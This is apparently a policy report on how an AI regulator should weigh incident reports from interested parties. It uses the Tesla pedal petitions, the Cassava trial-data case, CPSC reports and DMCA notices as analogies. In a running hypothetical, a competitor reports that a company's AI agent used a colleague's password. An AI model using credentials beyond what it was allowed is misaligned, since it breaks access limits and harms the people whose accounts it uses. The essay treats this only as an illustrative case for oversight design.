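In 97% of the relevant crashes with data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% the driver never braked, and in the rest they braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to press the brake. About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car, which fits that explanation.

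One driver said that a Model 3 had stopped in the driveway for the garage door to finish opening, then shot forward into a stone wall. In the video, the car never stops and the garage doors stay closed. According to the log, the accelerator went from 0% to 88% in about a second, and the driver braked roughly 0.4 seconds before hitting the wall.

Sparks had added a paper about this crash by Ronald Belt to the petition. Belt used the event data recorder's report to argue that a faulty switch had made the brake pedal work like an accelerator. But an error in Tesla's reporting software had reversed the acceleration figures, so the car appeared to slow down while it was speeding up. NHTSA's staff noticed that these figures conflicted with the speed readings, and Tesla confirmed the error. Belt could have made this mistake in good faith.

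Sparks also cited a parked, empty Model S that had moved down a driveway, and called the incident the first in which nobody could blame the driver. The log showed that the motors were off. The owner told investigators that fresh snow covered the sloping driveway, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid.

NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021. *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021), its closing summary of a review that covered 662,109 cars, attributes to driver error every unintended-acceleration crash for which the agency had data. NHTSA did not rule out acting if new evidence appeared.

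This evidence was strong, but 46% of the crashes had no data that investigators could review. Tesla also supplied much of the data, and both recorders took the pedal reading from the same part of the car, so their agreement could not rule out a false signal from the pedal. But a false signal would not explain why so few drivers braked. The brakes work independently of the motor controls, and a driver whose car surged forward by itself would normally have tried to use them.

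Nobody has shown that Sparks knew the accusation was wrong. The petition identified its sources and listed possible errors in its method, and Sparks was right that Tesla's data could resolve most of the question.

### Later petitions about Tesla's pedals

Belt (2023) then challenged the records themselves, arguing in *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Unintended Acceleration* that an electrical fault could raise the pedal reading in both the log and the event data recorder. NHTSA agreed in June 2023 to consider whether to revisit its 2021 decision, but it does not appear to have announced a result.

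In March 2023, Costas Lakafossis, who had investigated a Tesla crash in Greece, argued instead that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but that Tesla's design encouraged the mistake (Federal Register, 2026). Releasing the accelerator slows a Tesla, so its drivers get used to driving with one pedal and may press that pedal in an emergency. Lakafossis wanted Tesla to add software that would make drivers press the brake before the car could stop completely or go into reverse.

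NHTSA took three years to deny this petition. According to its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), most electric car makers use similar controls, and only a handful of collisions might have fitted the theory. In those collisions, the cars had responded correctly to their drivers. NHTSA also knew of no evidence that the proposed software would have prevented the collisions.

Pedal data could not fully answer Lakafossis's argument, because a log can show that a driver pressed the accelerator but not whether a different design would have prevented the mistake. Officials could face the same problem with Larkfield's agent. The log might prove that the agent used a colleague's password, but officials would need further tests to find out whether Larkfield's safeguards were worse than other companies'.

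### The petition to halt Cassava's trials

Cassava's main product was simufilam, an experimental drug for Alzheimer's disease. On 18 August 2021 Jordan Thomas, a lawyer at the firm Labaton Sucharow, filed a citizen petition about it for clients whom the petition did not name. Thomas (2021), in *Citizen Petition*, asked the FDA to halt two trials until it had audited the research behind the drug. The main allegations were:

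- Images in papers by Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York, and Lindsay Burns, a Cassava executive, showed signs of manipulation. The images were western blots, which scientists use to detect proteins.
- Some of the two scientists' experiments on brain tissue from dead patients used methods that defied logic.
- Biomarker results from a 2020 trial looked suspicious. (A biomarker is a measurable substance linked to a disease.) An outside laboratory had found that the drug did not work, but a second analysis of the same patients' samples found large improvements.

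The petition also said that no other laboratory had confirmed the basic science. It was based on public information, without access to Cassava's internal records.

Cassava's shares fell 30%, to $82, when the market opened after the petition became public, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava defends Alzheimer's science after citizen petition raises grave concerns*. That implies a previous price of about $117. A short seller who bought back shares at $82 could have made about $35 per share before anyone had checked any of the allegations.

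The petition letter did not mention that Thomas's clients held short positions. His law firm, Labaton Sucharow, acknowledged the positions in its *Rebuttal to 8/25/21 Cassava Sciences Press Release* (2021), after the share price had fallen. Two of the critics, David Bredt and Geoffrey Pitt, discussed their short selling in The Wall Street Journal that November. Reuters reported in *Cassava Sciences faces U.S. criminal probe tied to Alzheimer's drug, sources say* that they later told The New Yorker they no longer had a short position, but Reuters could not confirm this.

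Thomas had signed the usual certification that the petition included known information unfavourable to it. The stricter certification for petitions against generic drugs might not have revealed the short positions either, because it covers payments for filing a petition, and short sellers make their money from trading.

### The FDA's procedural denial

By November 2021 the petitioners had strengthened their accusation. Thomas (2021) wrote in *Third Supplement to Citizen's Petition Associated with Cassava Sciences, Inc* that evidence increasingly suggested Cassava had "doctored its research and clinical trial results".

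The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 without deciding whether its claims were true. According to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava scores a win as FDA declines to intervene in petition*, Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the agency's drug centre, wrote that it took the issues seriously but that the requests were "not the appropriate subject of a citizen petition". Endpoints News' *FDA rejects citizen petition claiming Cassava manipulated data* reports that the FDA said the law did not allow it to start an investigation in response to a citizen petition.

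Cassava's chief executive, Remi Barbier, welcomed the denial and repeated that the allegations were false. Andrej A (2022), in *FDA Denies Citizen Petitions Filed on Behalf of Short Selling Clients*, reposted the company's statement to supporters of the drug. The FDA's denial gave no view on the evidence, whereas NHTSA had examined it before denying Sparks's petition, but readers of Cassava's statement could easily have thought that the FDA had cleared the company. An AI authority that closes a report should state plainly whether it checked the facts. If it lacks the power to investigate, it should pass the report to an agency that can.

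### How the trial results changed

In September 2024 the SEC, the US securities regulator, described what had happened in the 2020 trial. The 64 patients each took either a placebo, 50 mg of simufilam or 100 mg of it. The trial was supposed to be blinded, meaning neither the patients nor the people testing their samples would know who had taken what.

A European laboratory tested seven biomarkers and found no meaningful benefit from simufilam. Cassava announced in May 2020 that the trial had missed its main goal, and its shares fell from $7.61 to $1.63 in a day. The company considered the laboratory's results too variable and asked Wang, who had helped invent the drug, to test the remaining samples.

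Burns had already sent Wang a summary of the earlier results, which gave the highest and lowest readings in each group. Wang had tested two other biomarkers and had a result for each patient, and so could match some patients to the summary's figures and work out which group they were in. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hoau-Yan Wang* (2024), Wang recorded this matching in spreadsheets and identified 23 patients, with two mistakes.

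In Wang's new tests, nearly all the patients improved except those he had marked as taking the placebo. When the SEC left out the 23 identified patients, the groups no longer differed significantly. That alone would be weaker evidence, because a smaller trial is less likely to produce a significant result, but the pattern was also missing from the two biomarkers Wang had tested before learning which patients were in which group. The SEC found that Wang had manipulated the results.

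Cassava published the results in September 2020 and said that the analysis was blinded. It described Wang's laboratory only as "an academic lab", although Wang was a paid consultant who owned shares in the company. The share price more than doubled, and Cassava later raised over $260 million from investors.

The company's memory results were also misleading. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), Burns knew which patients had taken the drug when deciding which ones to leave out. Burns removed the best and worst performers until the drug appeared to work, eventually excluding 40% of the patients.

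| Group | Average change in memory errors, all patients | Average change that Cassava reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 3.4 fewer | About 1.5 fewer |
| 50 mg | 2.8 fewer | 5.7 fewer |
| 100 mg | No change | About 4.5 fewer |

In the full results, patients on the placebo improved the most.

The SEC (2024) announced that Cassava had agreed to pay $40 million. Barbier agreed to pay $175,000, Burns $85,000 and Wang $50,000. Barbier also accepted a three-year ban from serving as a director or officer of a public company, and Burns a five-year ban. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. Cassava Sciences (2024) emphasised that the charges against the company and its former executives concerned negligence, which is less serious than deliberate fraud. The SEC accused Wang of fraud.

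### Which of the allegations held up

In June 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Wang for allegedly using false data, including manipulated western blots, to obtain research grants. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025, before trial, so no jury decided whether the images were false.

Simufilam failed in both of its large final trials, whose results came out in November 2024 and March 2025. These failures do not prove that anyone manipulated the earlier data, since most experimental Alzheimer's drugs fail even when scientists test them honestly.

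| Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A defect makes Teslas accelerate by themselves | NHTSA found no supporting evidence in the crashes for which it had data |
| Tesla's pedal design causes drivers' mistakes | NHTSA found too little evidence to investigate further |
| An outside laboratory found no benefit from simufilam | Confirmed |
| Someone manipulated the second set of biomarker results | The SEC found that Wang did; Wang neither admitted nor denied it |
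| Western blots in the scientists' papers were manipulated | No court decision; the SEC's order on Wang does not cover them |
| The experiments on brain tissue were not credible | The SEC's order on Wang does not cover them |

The petition to the FDA was therefore right about an important part of the trial data, but much of what else it claimed is unresolved. The SEC also found problems that the petition letter had not mentioned, such as the excluded memory results. It is unclear how much the petition contributed to the SEC's case.

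### Why motive was a poor guide to the truth

Both sets of petitioners stood to gain if investors believed them, and both companies said so publicly. A statement for Cassava in the Reuters article called the short selling "a major conflict of interest", and Tesla made the same argument in its reply to Sparks. Cassava also sued Bredt, Pitt and five other critics in November 2022, in Cassava Sciences' *Complaint* (2022). Tesla turned out to be right about its cars, while Cassava had published manipulated results, so the conflict-of-interest argument did not help distinguish the two cases.

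A short seller's financial motive is hard to interpret, partly because it can come from a true discovery. Someone who finds evidence of fraud has good reason to expect the share price to fall and to bet that it will. But a dishonest short seller can place the same bet first and look for an accusation afterwards. The accused have financial motives too. Wang owned shares and options in Cassava, and the company needed good results to raise money.

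Unlike a competitor, a short seller loses money if the accusation fails and the share price rises, which is a reason to check the facts. But that incentive is weak for someone who plans to buy the shares back within days, because the price can fall before anyone investigates.

A simple calculation shows how little an official should learn from motive alone. The official can update the odds that a report is true like this:

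new odds = old odds × (share of true reports with this feature ÷ share of false reports with it).

Suppose that half of all reports are true, and that reporters with an interest in the outcome file 60% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. Learning that a reporter has such an interest then lowers the chance that the report is true from 50% to 44%. Suppose also that officials can obtain a supporting log for 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. If they obtain one for this report, the chance that it is true rises to about 94%, compared with 95% if they had not known about the interest.

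These figures are invented, and two cases are too few to show how often short sellers are right. Motive would matter much more if reporters with a stake in the outcome filed nearly all the false reports and few of the true ones, but a good record would usually still outweigh motive.

The most useful records in both cases were those the reporters did not control. Sparks could not have altered Tesla's logs, and the petitioners could not have written Wang's spreadsheets. The accused company may control such records, though, and has its own reasons to alter or withhold them. Investigators could draw firmer conclusions when they could compare several records, such as a car's log and its video, or when a record predated the accusation. Logs from AI models need similar checks.

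### What disclosure of a financial interest should do

An AI authority should ask reporters whether they compete with the company, own its shares, have bet against them, or expect anyone to pay them if the company is harmed. Short sellers should also say when they placed the bet and whether it is still open.

Officials could use the answers to decide what else to ask. If Ostrey admitted that it sold a competing agent, they could ask whether that agent had the same fault, when Ostrey found the fault in Larkfield's, and which test results it had left out. If a short seller seemed to be spreading false reports to move a share price, officials could refer the matter to the SEC.

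A reporter's interest in the outcome should not be a reason to refuse a report or to demand more proof before opening a file. SEC staff doubted Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff partly because they thought he wanted money. Keeping the disclosure of interest from the person who first checks the technical evidence could reduce this bias. A colleague could read the disclosure instead and add any questions about missing information.

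The authority should normally keep the disclosure from the target at first. Larkfield can explain what its agent did without knowing who complained, and if it learned that the report came from Ostrey, it could campaign against Ostrey instead of answering. Larkfield might still guess who reported it. It would have a stronger right to know if officials were about to impose a penalty based mainly on Ostrey's word, because the case would then depend partly on Ostrey's honesty. A case based on Larkfield's own logs would depend much less on who reported the incident.

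Confidentiality makes less sense once a reporter goes public. People who sold Cassava shares on the first morning might have wanted to know that the accusers were betting on the share price falling. If Ostrey tells journalists or customers that it has reported Larkfield, it should say in the same statement that it is a competitor. This would give Larkfield an easy reply, but hiding the interest could damage a true report more if Larkfield revealed it later.

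The same disclosure rules should apply to whoever checks the report. Cassava's investors would probably have been more sceptical of the second analysis if the company had told them that the "academic lab" belonged to one of the drug's inventors.

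## Complaints that take effect before anyone checks them: product safety reports and copyright notices

The US road safety agency studied the Tesla petition for a year before deciding, and Tesla kept selling cars throughout. Some complaints take effect much sooner. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees goods such as cots and ovens, must publish most complete safety reports within a few weeks, even if nobody has confirmed them. American copyright law gives websites a strong reason to remove material as soon as a copyright owner complains. A competitor using either channel can hurt its target without convincing an official or a judge.

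### How a safety report gets onto SaferProducts.gov

In 2008, after recalls of dangerous cots and toys, Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to build a public database of safety reports. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *SaferProducts.gov* (2016), earlier law had made it hard for the agency to tell the public about a particular product without the manufacturer's permission, so many hazards stayed hidden until a recall. The database opened in March 2011.

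The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child care providers and public safety bodies to file product safety reports. The list leaves out competitors, but the CPSC's regulations define "consumer" broadly enough to include professional engineers and people who saw someone else use the product, so a competitor's engineer could probably qualify.

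Reporters must identify the product and its maker, describe an injury or a risk of one, give their contact details and declare that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. They don't have to attach evidence. The process then runs as follows:

1. Within five business days, the CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer. It leaves out the reporter's name unless the reporter has agreed in writing to share it.
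2. The manufacturer may write a comment for publication, ask the CPSC to remove trade secrets, or object that the report is materially inaccurate.
3. The CPSC publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer, or on the fifteenth if the report gives no model or serial number.
4. If an objection about accuracy arrives before publication, the CPSC must hold the report back for up to five more days.
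5. If the CPSC finds a material inaccuracy, it must leave out the false information, correct it or add an explanation. For a report that is already public, it has seven business days after the finding to do this.

Under CPSC (2014) regulations, information is materially inaccurate if it is false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. Anyone who objects must prove the error and promise to help the CPSC defend its decision if someone challenges it in court. The agency prefers correcting a report to excluding it.

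The five-day hold dates from August 2011. Before then, the CPSC had to publish on the tenth day even if it was still considering an objection.

If AI incident reports followed the same timetable, Ostrey could file three weeks before Larkfield's launch and have its accusation published around launch day. Larkfield would at least have received the report two weeks before publication and could publish its reply alongside it, which the US state laws on AI incidents don't guarantee.

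There is little sign that competitors have flooded the database. According to the Consumer Federation of America, it held 29,023 reports by June 2016, and consumers had filed 97% of them. But reporters choose their own category, so a competitor's employee could claim to be a consumer. Safety Research & Strategies' *Triple Threat* notes that in a government audit of the first 12,030 reports, more than 97% of reporters "identified themselves as consumers".

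An earlier audit by the GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the CPSC had generally resolved objections about accuracy and still published most of the disputed reports on time. But one mistake can matter a great deal to a small company. Of the 3,812 manufacturers in the database in 2016, 63% had only one report against them, so a parent looking up one of those companies would see only that report.

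### The report about a baby carrier

By 2016, only one company had sued to keep a report out of the database. On 9 September 2011, a local government agency told the CPSC that a one-month-old baby in Maryland had died after the mother took the baby strawberry picking in an Ergobaby carrier. The agency wrote that the medical examiner considered the cause undetermined, but in the same sentence called it "sudden infant death from the infant carrier". The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in that suit, *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012), reproduces the report and three later versions of it.

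Ergobaby objected that the medical examiner had not blamed the carrier. The autopsy had found no disease or injury to explain the death, and the examiner could not rule out suffocation. The CPSC agreed that the report was materially inaccurate and wrote a second version, saying that rebreathing exhaled air in the heat could have contributed. Ergobaby objected to that version too, and the CPSC again agreed. On 17 October it produced a third version, calling the case undetermined and no longer blaming the carrier directly. By then 38 days had passed, more than the 20 business days the law normally allows, and Ergobaby sued that day.

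The lawsuit produced the most useful evidence. Around the time it decided to publish the third version, the CPSC had begun its own investigation and obtained the fire department's record of the emergency. The crew had seen an object in the baby's airway and failed to remove it. A forensic pathologist who gave evidence for Ergobaby concluded that the baby had choked. Jonathan Midgett, who reviewed the case for the CPSC, agreed, but thought the carrier might have kept the adults from noticing. A senior CPSC official disputed that the baby had choked but gave no reason.

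In January 2012 the CPSC proposed a fourth version of the report that corrected only the carrier's name. It rejected Ergobaby's next objection, saying the company had not met its burden of proof. In July the judge barred the CPSC from publishing the report because it was misleading and did not describe a harm related to using the carrier. The chance of such a link was "significantly lower than a coin flip", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012). The CPSC appealed but withdrew the appeal in December, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

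The local agency had nothing to gain by harming Ergobaby, so asking about its motives would not have revealed the mistake. The fire department's record did far more to explain the death than three rounds of editing. The crew had written it in May, almost four months before the report reached the CPSC, so an official could have asked for it in the first week.

The ruling could also make the database less useful if the CPSC applied it strictly. Midgett was only guessing that the carrier hid the baby's distress in this case, but many carriers could pose that danger. An agency can detect such a danger only by collecting many reports, most of which will not prove that a product caused harm. The agency could keep doubtful reports for its own analysts and publish only those it has checked.

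### The Fourth Circuit's ruling against secrecy

Ergobaby had asked to conduct its lawsuit in secret. The trial judge took nine months to rule on this request, and meanwhile almost the whole case stayed hidden. The judge then let the company appear as "Company Doe" and released an opinion with nearly all the facts blacked out.

Three consumer groups appealed. In April 2014, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ordered the trial court to unseal the entire record (*Company Doe v. Public Citizen*). It held that a company's wish to protect its reputation does not override the public's constitutional right to see court records. It also found no credible evidence that unsealing the record would harm Ergobaby, especially since the company had won. The law entitled Ergobaby to keep a false report out of the database but did not give it a right to sue in secret.

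Judge Hamilton agreed with the result reluctantly, because a false report could ruin a company online and, in the judge's view, "the game often will be over before it begins". The judge would probably have voted the other way if Ergobaby had produced expert evidence of severe financial harm.

According to Public Citizen, one of the groups that appealed, Ergobaby identified itself as Company Doe in May 2014, and the record became public in June. The Washington Examiner's *Ergobaby is 'Company Doe' in product safety case* reports that the company's chief executive, Margaret Hardin, asked parents not to lose confidence in its carriers "based upon one false report". The accusation is now public, but the court opinion in which it appears also contains the evidence against it.

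Hamilton's worry applies better to a company about to launch, like Larkfield, than to Ergobaby, which already had customers and could wait for a court to clear it.

### Removing material when a copyright owner complains

Copyright notices can do damage even faster than reports to the CPSC. Congress adopted the rules for these notices in 1998 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, describes the rules as a compromise between publishers and internet companies. A website is generally not liable for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. A website that refuses may have to defend itself in court, so removing the material is usually safer.

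The user can object by sending a counter-notice. The website then has to wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring the material, and must leave it down if the copyright owner sues in that time. The law demands a stronger oath from the user than from the person who complained. The user has to swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, while the person who complained swears only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner.

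The waiting period before a removed video is restored can matter more than the final decision. In October 2008, three weeks before the US presidential election, John McCain's campaign complained that copyright notices were taking its videos off YouTube. Seltzer, a legal scholar, recounts that the campaign objected to the waiting period and asked YouTube to have lawyers review notices against candidates' videos. If Ostrey sent a false notice against Larkfield's demonstration video two weeks before the launch, the video would stay offline until launch day even if Larkfield replied within the hour.

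### How many copyright notices are doubtful

Urban and Quilter (2006), in *Efficient Process or Chilling Effects*, examined nearly 900 copyright notices from a public archive, most of them sent to Google. In an early summary quoted by Copycense (2005), they reported that businesses targeting apparent competitors had sent 57% of the notices asking Google to remove links from its search index. About 30% of all the notices raised an obvious question for a court, such as whether the copying was fair use.

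Critics disputed these results from the start. Plagiarism Today's *Study Chronicles DMCA Abuses* called many of the study's conclusions "questionable at best". The archive depended on companies that chose to share their notices, so the sample may not have been typical. The 57% figure also describes who sent the notices, not how many were false. Competitors will send many valid notices, because an online shop's product photographs are more likely to appear on a competing shop's site than anywhere else.

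Ten years later, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied a much larger collection of more than 108 million requests from six months of 2013, 99.8% of which concerned Google's web search. They checked a sample of 1,826 and judged over 28% questionable, as TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports. That figure includes the 4.2% in which the material clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. If the sample was representative, about 4.5 million requests had this basic error.

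Most of these mistakes probably had nothing to do with competition. By 2013 large entertainment companies were using software to send notices in bulk, and Urban and colleagues found that such systems gave people little opportunity to check the notices. Notices about Google's image search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses, were worse. About 70% were questionable, largely because one person had sent more than half of the notices. More than a third of the remaining notices were also questionable.

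A critic at the University of Akron objected that the researchers had sampled only 1,826 of 108 million requests and had not explained clearly how they chose them. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate the share of questionable requests to within about two percentage points, however large the collection. Whether the sample was random matters much more. We also can't generalize the results to websites other than Google.

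Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* adds that Google, which receives the notices, helped pay for the research. That is a good reason to examine how the researchers classified borderline notices. But the 4.2% figure is harder to dismiss than the 28% figure, because anyone can compare a notice about one film with the web page it targeted.

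Seng, a law professor in Singapore, used software to check three million copyright notices that Google received from 2011 to 2015. Almost all met the basic formal requirements, but at least 5.5% contained other errors. An AI authority should therefore not assume that a properly completed form is accurate, especially if software filled it in.

All these studies look for notices that people should not have sent. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that copyright owners and other victims have provided much less data about valid complaints that websites ignored. Without that data, nobody can say whether stricter rules for senders would do more good than harm.

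### Why false notices are rarely punished

Under the DMCA, anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice must pay the damages it causes, including the other side's legal fees. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, was the first company to lose under this rule. In 2003 it sent notices against websites that had published internal emails about problems with its machines. A federal judge in California ruled in 2004 that no reasonable copyright owner could have thought that copyright protected some of those emails, and Diebold paid $125,000. Companies accused of selling dangerous products can therefore also misuse a complaints channel to silence their critics.

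A later case made the penalty much harder to use. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted on YouTube a short video of toddlers in the family kitchen with a Prince song playing in the background. Universal Music had YouTube remove it, and Loren (2011) mentions the notice as a troubling example. YouTube restored the video about six weeks later, and Lenz sued Universal for misrepresentation.

In *Lenz v. Universal*, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the court held that a sender who honestly believes the material infringes copyright is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. A target usually has to prove that the sender knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or never considered fair use. The two sides settled without a trial in 2018, 11 years after the notice.

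A careless sender is safer under the copyright rule, which requires proof that the sender lied, than under the test for sham lawsuits, which starts with what a reasonable person would expect. A target needs the sender's emails or testimony to prove a lie, and getting them costs far more than most people lose when a video is taken down for two weeks. Some senders also use false names or live abroad.

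Platforms are in a better position to sue than the shops targeted, because they can see all the notices one sender has filed. In 2023 Google sued two people in Vietnam, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to competing sellers. A shop that received one of those notices could easily have taken it for an honest mistake.

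### Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU lets platforms act on such patterns without going to court. Article 23 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total notices these made up, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. The same article requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal material.

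A notice is manifestly unfounded if an ordinary person could see it was wrong without analysing it. Nobody has to prove that the sender lied or that the target lost money, so this rule is much easier to apply than the American one. However, this rule does little about a single false notice sent just before a launch, and a suspended sender can send more notices under another name.

Platforms must publish how many of these suspensions they impose. An EU template has standardised the data since July 2025, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026. No study seems to have combined the platforms' figures for 2025 and 2026 yet, so it is unclear how often they suspend people for unfounded notices or whether those people behave better afterwards.

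### Penalties that don't frighten honest reporters

| Channel | What can lead to a penalty | Consequence for the person who filed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferProducts.gov | Knowingly lying to a federal agency | Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors must prove the reporter knew |
| US copyright notices | Knowingly making a material misrepresentation | Damages and legal fees | The target must sue, and an honest but unreasonable belief is a defence |
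| Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act | Frequently sending manifestly unfounded notices | Temporary suspension after a warning | A single false notice goes unpunished |
| FDA petitions against generic drugs | A false certification, or filing mainly for delay without a valid issue | Prosecution for perjury, or denial and referral to the FTC | The FDA has seldom found that a company filed for delay |
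| US state laws on AI incidents | No specific rule for outsiders who report a developer | General laws, such as those on defamation | Officials have no quick response to repeated false reports |

A fine for every report that turned out to be wrong would deter honest people, though it would be simple to apply. Suppose a researcher is 70% sure that a model has a dangerous fault, and the fine is $10,000. The expected cost of reporting is 30% of $10,000, or $3,000, which is a lot for someone who is trying to help the public.

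Suppose instead that the authority fines only deliberate liars, but mistakes 2% of honest errors for lies. The researcher's expected cost falls to $60:

chance of being wrong × chance that officials mistake the error for a lie × fine = 0.3 × 0.02 × $10,000.

The same fine would hardly deter Ostrey. If a false report would earn the company $1 million and officials had a one-in-five chance of proving the lie, its expected fine would be $2,000. The fine would have to be $5 million to cancel the gain. But a fine that large would raise the researcher's expected cost to $30,000, even though officials rarely punish honest mistakes.

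These numbers are invented, but no single fine can work well for both an individual and a large company. An authority could set fines for deliberate lies according to the filer's revenue or the profit it expected to make. For careless reports, it could start with a warning and then require evidence with every later report the company files.

The authority should be cautious about copying Article 23's suspension of senders. When a platform ignores a valid copyright notice from a suspended sender, the owner of a song may lose some money. But if the authority stopped reading Ostrey's reports after several bad ones, it might miss the one that described a dangerous model. It could instead put those reports at the back of the queue and still have someone look at each one.

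## How much evidence each official step should require

Officials need little evidence to move a careless company's reports to the back of the queue, because a mistake only delays those reports. They need much more to take Larkfield's agent off the market. An authority should therefore decide how strong the evidence must be for each step it can take.

### Four legal standards

Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect wrongdoing, not just a hunch. American police need it to stop someone briefly in the street. The European Commission needs something similar before it searches a company's offices for evidence of a cartel. American agencies can often demand business records with less evidence, if the records are relevant to an inquiry they are legally allowed to make.

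Substantial evidence means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if another reasonable person might reject it. American courts use this standard mainly to review an agency's factual findings from a formal hearing. The judge asks whether the agency could reasonably have reached its conclusion, not whether the conclusion was right.

The preponderance of the evidence standard requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Most American civil suits and the SEC's own hearings use this standard. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied a more-likely-than-not test to the Commission's predictions about a merger of British mobile phone companies.

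Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable. American courts require it before a state can confine someone to a psychiatric hospital or end a parent's rights over a child, because a mistake would do grave harm.

EU law has no equally tidy set of standards. To fine a company for breaking competition law, the European Commission needs precise and consistent evidence, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

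### Why the proof should rise with the harm of a mistake

A step is worth taking when its expected benefit, if the report is true, is greater than its expected cost if the report is false. The break-even point is

required chance that the report is true = cost of a mistaken step ÷ (cost of a mistaken step + benefit if the report is true).

Suppose that answering a written question costs Larkfield $10,000 in staff time, and that if the reported fault is real, the question leads to a fix that saves customers $1 million. Officials should ask the question even if the report has only a 1% chance of being true. Now suppose that holding Larkfield's release for a month costs the company $30 million and, if the fault is real, prevents damage worth $20 million more than that. Officials should then be at least 60% sure that the fault is real before they order the hold.

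These figures are invented. A competitor could exploit the formula by exaggerating the possible damage. If Ostrey claimed that the agent could cause $3 billion of damage, the chance needed to justify the same hold would fall from 60% to about 1%, and Ostrey could get the release held on almost no evidence. Officials should therefore ask for evidence of how much harm the fault could do, as well as evidence that it exists.

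The table applies this reasoning to the steps an AI authority might take.

| Step | Proof it should require | What a mistake costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Log a report | A description specific enough to check | Almost nothing, if the report stays confidential |
| Ask the company questions | A plausible account of something the authority is responsible for | Some staff time |
| Demand records | Reasonable suspicion, based on at least one fact that officials have checked | Legal fees and a risk to trade secrets |
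| Test the model with the company's help | Reasonable suspicion, and a question that the records leave open | Engineers' time and access to unreleased work |
| Restrict the model temporarily | Substantial evidence of serious harm that would happen before officials could finish checking | Lost sales, and possibly lost customers |
| Impose a fine | A preponderance of the evidence | Money and reputation |
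| Withdraw the model indefinitely | Clear and convincing evidence | Possibly the whole business |

Officials don't have to take the steps in this order. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, so the authority could test Ostrey's claim on Larkfield's public preview before asking Larkfield anything.

A temporary restriction or any stronger step should require at least some evidence from a source that the reporter does not control. Otherwise, a well-forged log alone could stop a release.

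If officials have good evidence that a model could kill people but lack the clear proof needed to withdraw it indefinitely, they could renew a temporary restriction while they investigate. Each renewal should require more evidence than the last, so that the restriction doesn't become permanent by default.

### When officials can act on less

Urgency justifies acting on weaker evidence only if serious harm is likely before officials can check. If a test takes two days and Larkfield's release is two weeks away, holding the release today prevents no harm. Urgency could justify acting before the test is finished if Larkfield's customers were already using the agent and criminals were exploiting the fault.

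Existing laws allow for emergencies in a similar way. Under EU competition law, the Commission can impose interim measures if it makes a preliminary finding that a company has broken the rules and waiting risks serious and irreparable damage. In the United States, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, but must then offer the maker a quick hearing.

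An AI authority that acts early should restrict as little as possible. For example, it could block an agent's access to stored passwords and leave the rest of the product on sale. The restriction should expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had neither safeguard, and officials have published no evidence that waiting a few days to test Fable 5 would have been dangerous.

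### A hypothetical with 200 reports

Suppose an authority receives 200 reports in a year, of which 20 are true. Its first screen passes 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. That lets through 18 true reports and 36 false ones, so only a third of the reports that pass are true.

A second screen with the same error rates would raise that share to about 69%, if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. The first screen might be an official reading the transcript the reporter sent, and the second might be a check against the developer's log.

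| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| After the first screen | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| After a second, independent screen | 16.2 | 7.2 | 69% |
| After a second screen, if half of the 36 false reports always fool it | 16.2 | 21.6 | 43% |
| After a second screen that repeats all the first one's decisions | 18 | 36 | 33% |

The last two rows show what happens when the screens share an error. If two officials read the same doctored transcript, the second is likely to believe it because the first did, so their agreement adds little evidence. The same can happen when two laboratories use the same faulty test, or when a second agency relies on the first agency's summary. Officials should therefore count the separate sources that support a claim rather than the people who have endorsed it.

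A competitor could also make the screens' results less reliable by filing more false reports. If Ostrey added 200, the share of true reports would fall to 19% among those that passed the first screen and 52% among those that passed the second, even though both screens were as accurate as before. An authority that never updated its estimate would trust the reports too much.

A one-in-three chance that a report is true is enough to justify asking a company questions, and if officials have also checked a specific fact, it could justify demanding records. It is too low for a fine. Even 69% is only an average for all the reports that pass both screens, and officials should fine Larkfield only if they have evidence about its own agent, not because reports like this one are usually true.

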